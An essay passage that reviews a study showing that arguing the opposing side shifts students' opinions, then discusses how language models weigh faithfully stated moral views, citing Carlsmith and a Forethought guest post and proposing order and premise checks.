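In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) ran an Ideological Turing Test with students at a large American university. The students first rated their positions on issues such as abortion law on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly assigned them to defend either their own side or the other. After 25 minutes of preparation, some students debated another student in an anonymous 25-minute chat, and others wrote an essay. Fellow students judged who was pretending and who had the better argument. The performance bonus depended mainly on being judged both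 to be sincere and to have the better argument.

The final sample was 203 students. The table shows how far they moved towards the other side or towards the middle, in standard deviations.

| | Writing | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Argued the other side, immediately afterwards | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Argued their own side, immediately afterwards | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Difference between them | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Argued the other side, two to six weeks later | 0.73 | 0.50 |
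| Difference from those who argued their own side, two to six weeks later | 0.78 | 0.22 (not significant) |

The abstract gives 0.51 for the immediate change in debate, but the results section gives 0.61. The second figure is probably right, because Gamba and colleagues report a difference of 0.42, which is 0.61 minus 0.19.

The differences between the two groups are better evidence than the changes within each group. Only students with an opinion on an issue could argue about it, and people who have just picked a side or an extreme answer may drift towards the middle when asked again. Students who argued their own side could drift too, so comparing the groups removes this effect.

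Comparing the two columns is less reliable, because the researchers didn't randomly assign students to writing or debate. They ran the debates in autumn 2023 with 151 students and the writing sessions in autumn 2024 with 52. The two groups had similar backgrounds and opinions, but a presidential election was under way in 2024, and the language models students could use to prepare had improved. The study is therefore good evidence that arguing the other side moves people, but only weak evidence that writing moves them more than debating does.

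The students who performed best didn't change their opinions more than the others. Those who won on both argument and authenticity changed theirs slightly less at first, by 0.28 standard deviations, although that estimate combines students who argued their own side with students who argued the other. Gamba and colleagues suggest that preparing the argument mattered more than arguing it well. All the students had said they were willing to discuss the issue, so people with more fixed opinions might have changed theirs less.

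This particularly undermines the second half of Caplan's inference, that a view is more likely to be true if explaining it leads people to agree with it. The students argued against whatever they had believed before. If supporters and opponents of an abortion law moved towards each other, they can't all have been moving towards the truth, unless the truth lies between their positions. Some agreement seems to come from the exercise itself. Hannon noticed this danger in a footnote, worrying that successfully empathising with a terrorist might incline him towards terrorism.

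An editor or a judge who relies on somebody's summary of both sides should therefore consider that writing it may have changed that person's opinion. One precaution is to have one person state the views and another weigh them. If the same person has to do both, she can record her opinion beforehand and then spend equal time on each side. A researcher could also vary which side comes first and see whether the order affects the verdict. The study tested only people, but the same comparison would show whether arguing a case shifts a language model's later judgments in the same way.

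### From stating views to weighing them

Suppose a language model states every major view about animal experiments faithfully, and someone then asks it whether a hospital may test a new heart valve on pigs. The model has to use those views to reach an answer, and an ideological Turing test doesn't check that step.

Checking whether an argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are, catches a different set of mistakes. Consider this argument:

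> An experiment is wrong if it causes more suffering than it prevents. This experiment prevents more suffering than it causes. So it is not wrong.

A utilitarian, who thinks that only the balance of wellbeing matters, might readily endorse this argument, so it could pass the endorsement test even though it is invalid. The first premise gives one way for an experiment to be wrong, but there may be others, such as violating the pig's rights. An animal rights advocate could therefore accept both premises and reject the conclusion. The utilitarian can make the argument valid by changing "if" to "if and only if" in the first premise, which then becomes the premise for the advocate to dispute.

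An argument can also be valid but misstate the view it is meant to represent. "Whatever benefits a human is permissible; this experiment benefits a human; so it is permissible" is valid, but almost nobody who defends animal research believes the first premise, so researchers who use animals would reject the argument as a statement of their view.

Whether an argument is valid has a more definite answer than whether it has been stated faithfully. Once someone has translated an argument into formal logic, a program can check a proof of it and will give the same verdict every time. But the form of an argument alone doesn't reveal many informal fallacies, such as attacking a position that nobody holds. The translation also has to be faithful, or the program will check a different argument from the one that was made. Checking validity and stating views faithfully are therefore complementary skills.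 A model could have both and still answer the question about the pigs badly, for example by counting how many schools are in favour or by giving the most weight to whichever view it described last.

Carlsmith's January 2026 essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* offers a useful way to describe the gap. He works on Claude's values at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He thinks that philosophy partly involves extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases, and that advanced AI systems will often have to do this. For example, a system that can predict people's reactions very accurately will have to decide which ways of talking to them count as manipulation. It may not be able to ask them, because how it explains the problem could determine their answer.

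Carlsmith distinguishes the *capability* to do philosophy in ways that people would endorse on reflection from the *disposition* to do it. He expects more advanced systems to gain the capability eventually, and he considers disposition the main problem. An ideological Turing test measures a capability. A model that passes knows how Kantians would extend the idea of manipulation to a new case, but it could ignore that knowledge when it deals with a customer.

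He also explains why the final step is hard to train. Forecasters eventually find out what happened, but ethics offers no such feedback. We can observe that people have reached a consensus, but that doesn't show they are right. He suspects that ethics may have no objectively correct method to teach, only methods that particular people would endorse, so a developer has to ask whose version of philosophy the system should learn. Choosing judges for a divided school of thought raises a similar question, but testers can report results for each faction separately, while a system that has to act must settle on one answer.

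His proposed methods include training on excellent human examples, having excellent philosophers evaluate the reasoning, and studying how systems behave when they can reflect on their own views. He particularly wants examples of people applying a principle to a new case as it comes up, rather than the broad theoretical arguments of most academic papers. A set of faithful reconstructions would contain few such examples unless it included new cases.

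*Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post by the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog for the research organisation Forethought, is more optimistic. The writer gives odds of about 60% that AI systems could in principle discover the right answers to important moral questions. In one proposed plan, philosophers grade models on how well they reason rather than on whether they reach conclusions the graders like. The improved models then grade the next generation, and so on. Faithful reconstruction suits this plan because a Kantian grader can give a model full marks for stating utilitarianism without agreeing with it.

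Bentham's Bulldog also describes the plan's main weakness. Careful reasoning may only make beliefs more consistent, so someone who begins with the wrong intuitions may stay wrong. Perhaps the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian are equally good philosophers, and better grading would never bring them to agree. Each could learn to state the other's view perfectly, which would clear up their misunderstandings, but they would still disagree.

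Another plan, which the post credits to Carl Shulman, is to build systems that form beliefs in different ways, varying the weight they give to intuitions, for example, or to the simplicity of a theory. Developers would see which system does best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and then ask it about ethics. The post acknowledges that the best way to reason about forecasts may not be the best way to reason about ethics, and a reader of the Forethought newsletter was sympathetic to that objection.

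Ideological Turing tests could supply some of the checkable questions, and these would at least be about philosophy. But "What do utilitarians think about the pigs?" is a factual question about utilitarians. A system could learn to answer it by getting better at predicting people, much as it learns to forecast elections, without getting any better at deciding what should happen to the pigs.

Developers can still catch some bad weighing without knowing the right answer. They can present the same faithful accounts in a different order, or replace the names of the schools with letters, and see whether the model's verdict changes. They can also ask the model which premise its verdict depends on, then ask for a verdict again supposing that premise is false. If it gives the same verdict with the same confidence, the verdict didn't depend on the premise it named. A model could pass all of these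 checks and still be consistently wrong, but if its verdict about the pigs changes because the utilitarian account came second, it has made a mistake that Kantians and utilitarians can both recognise.
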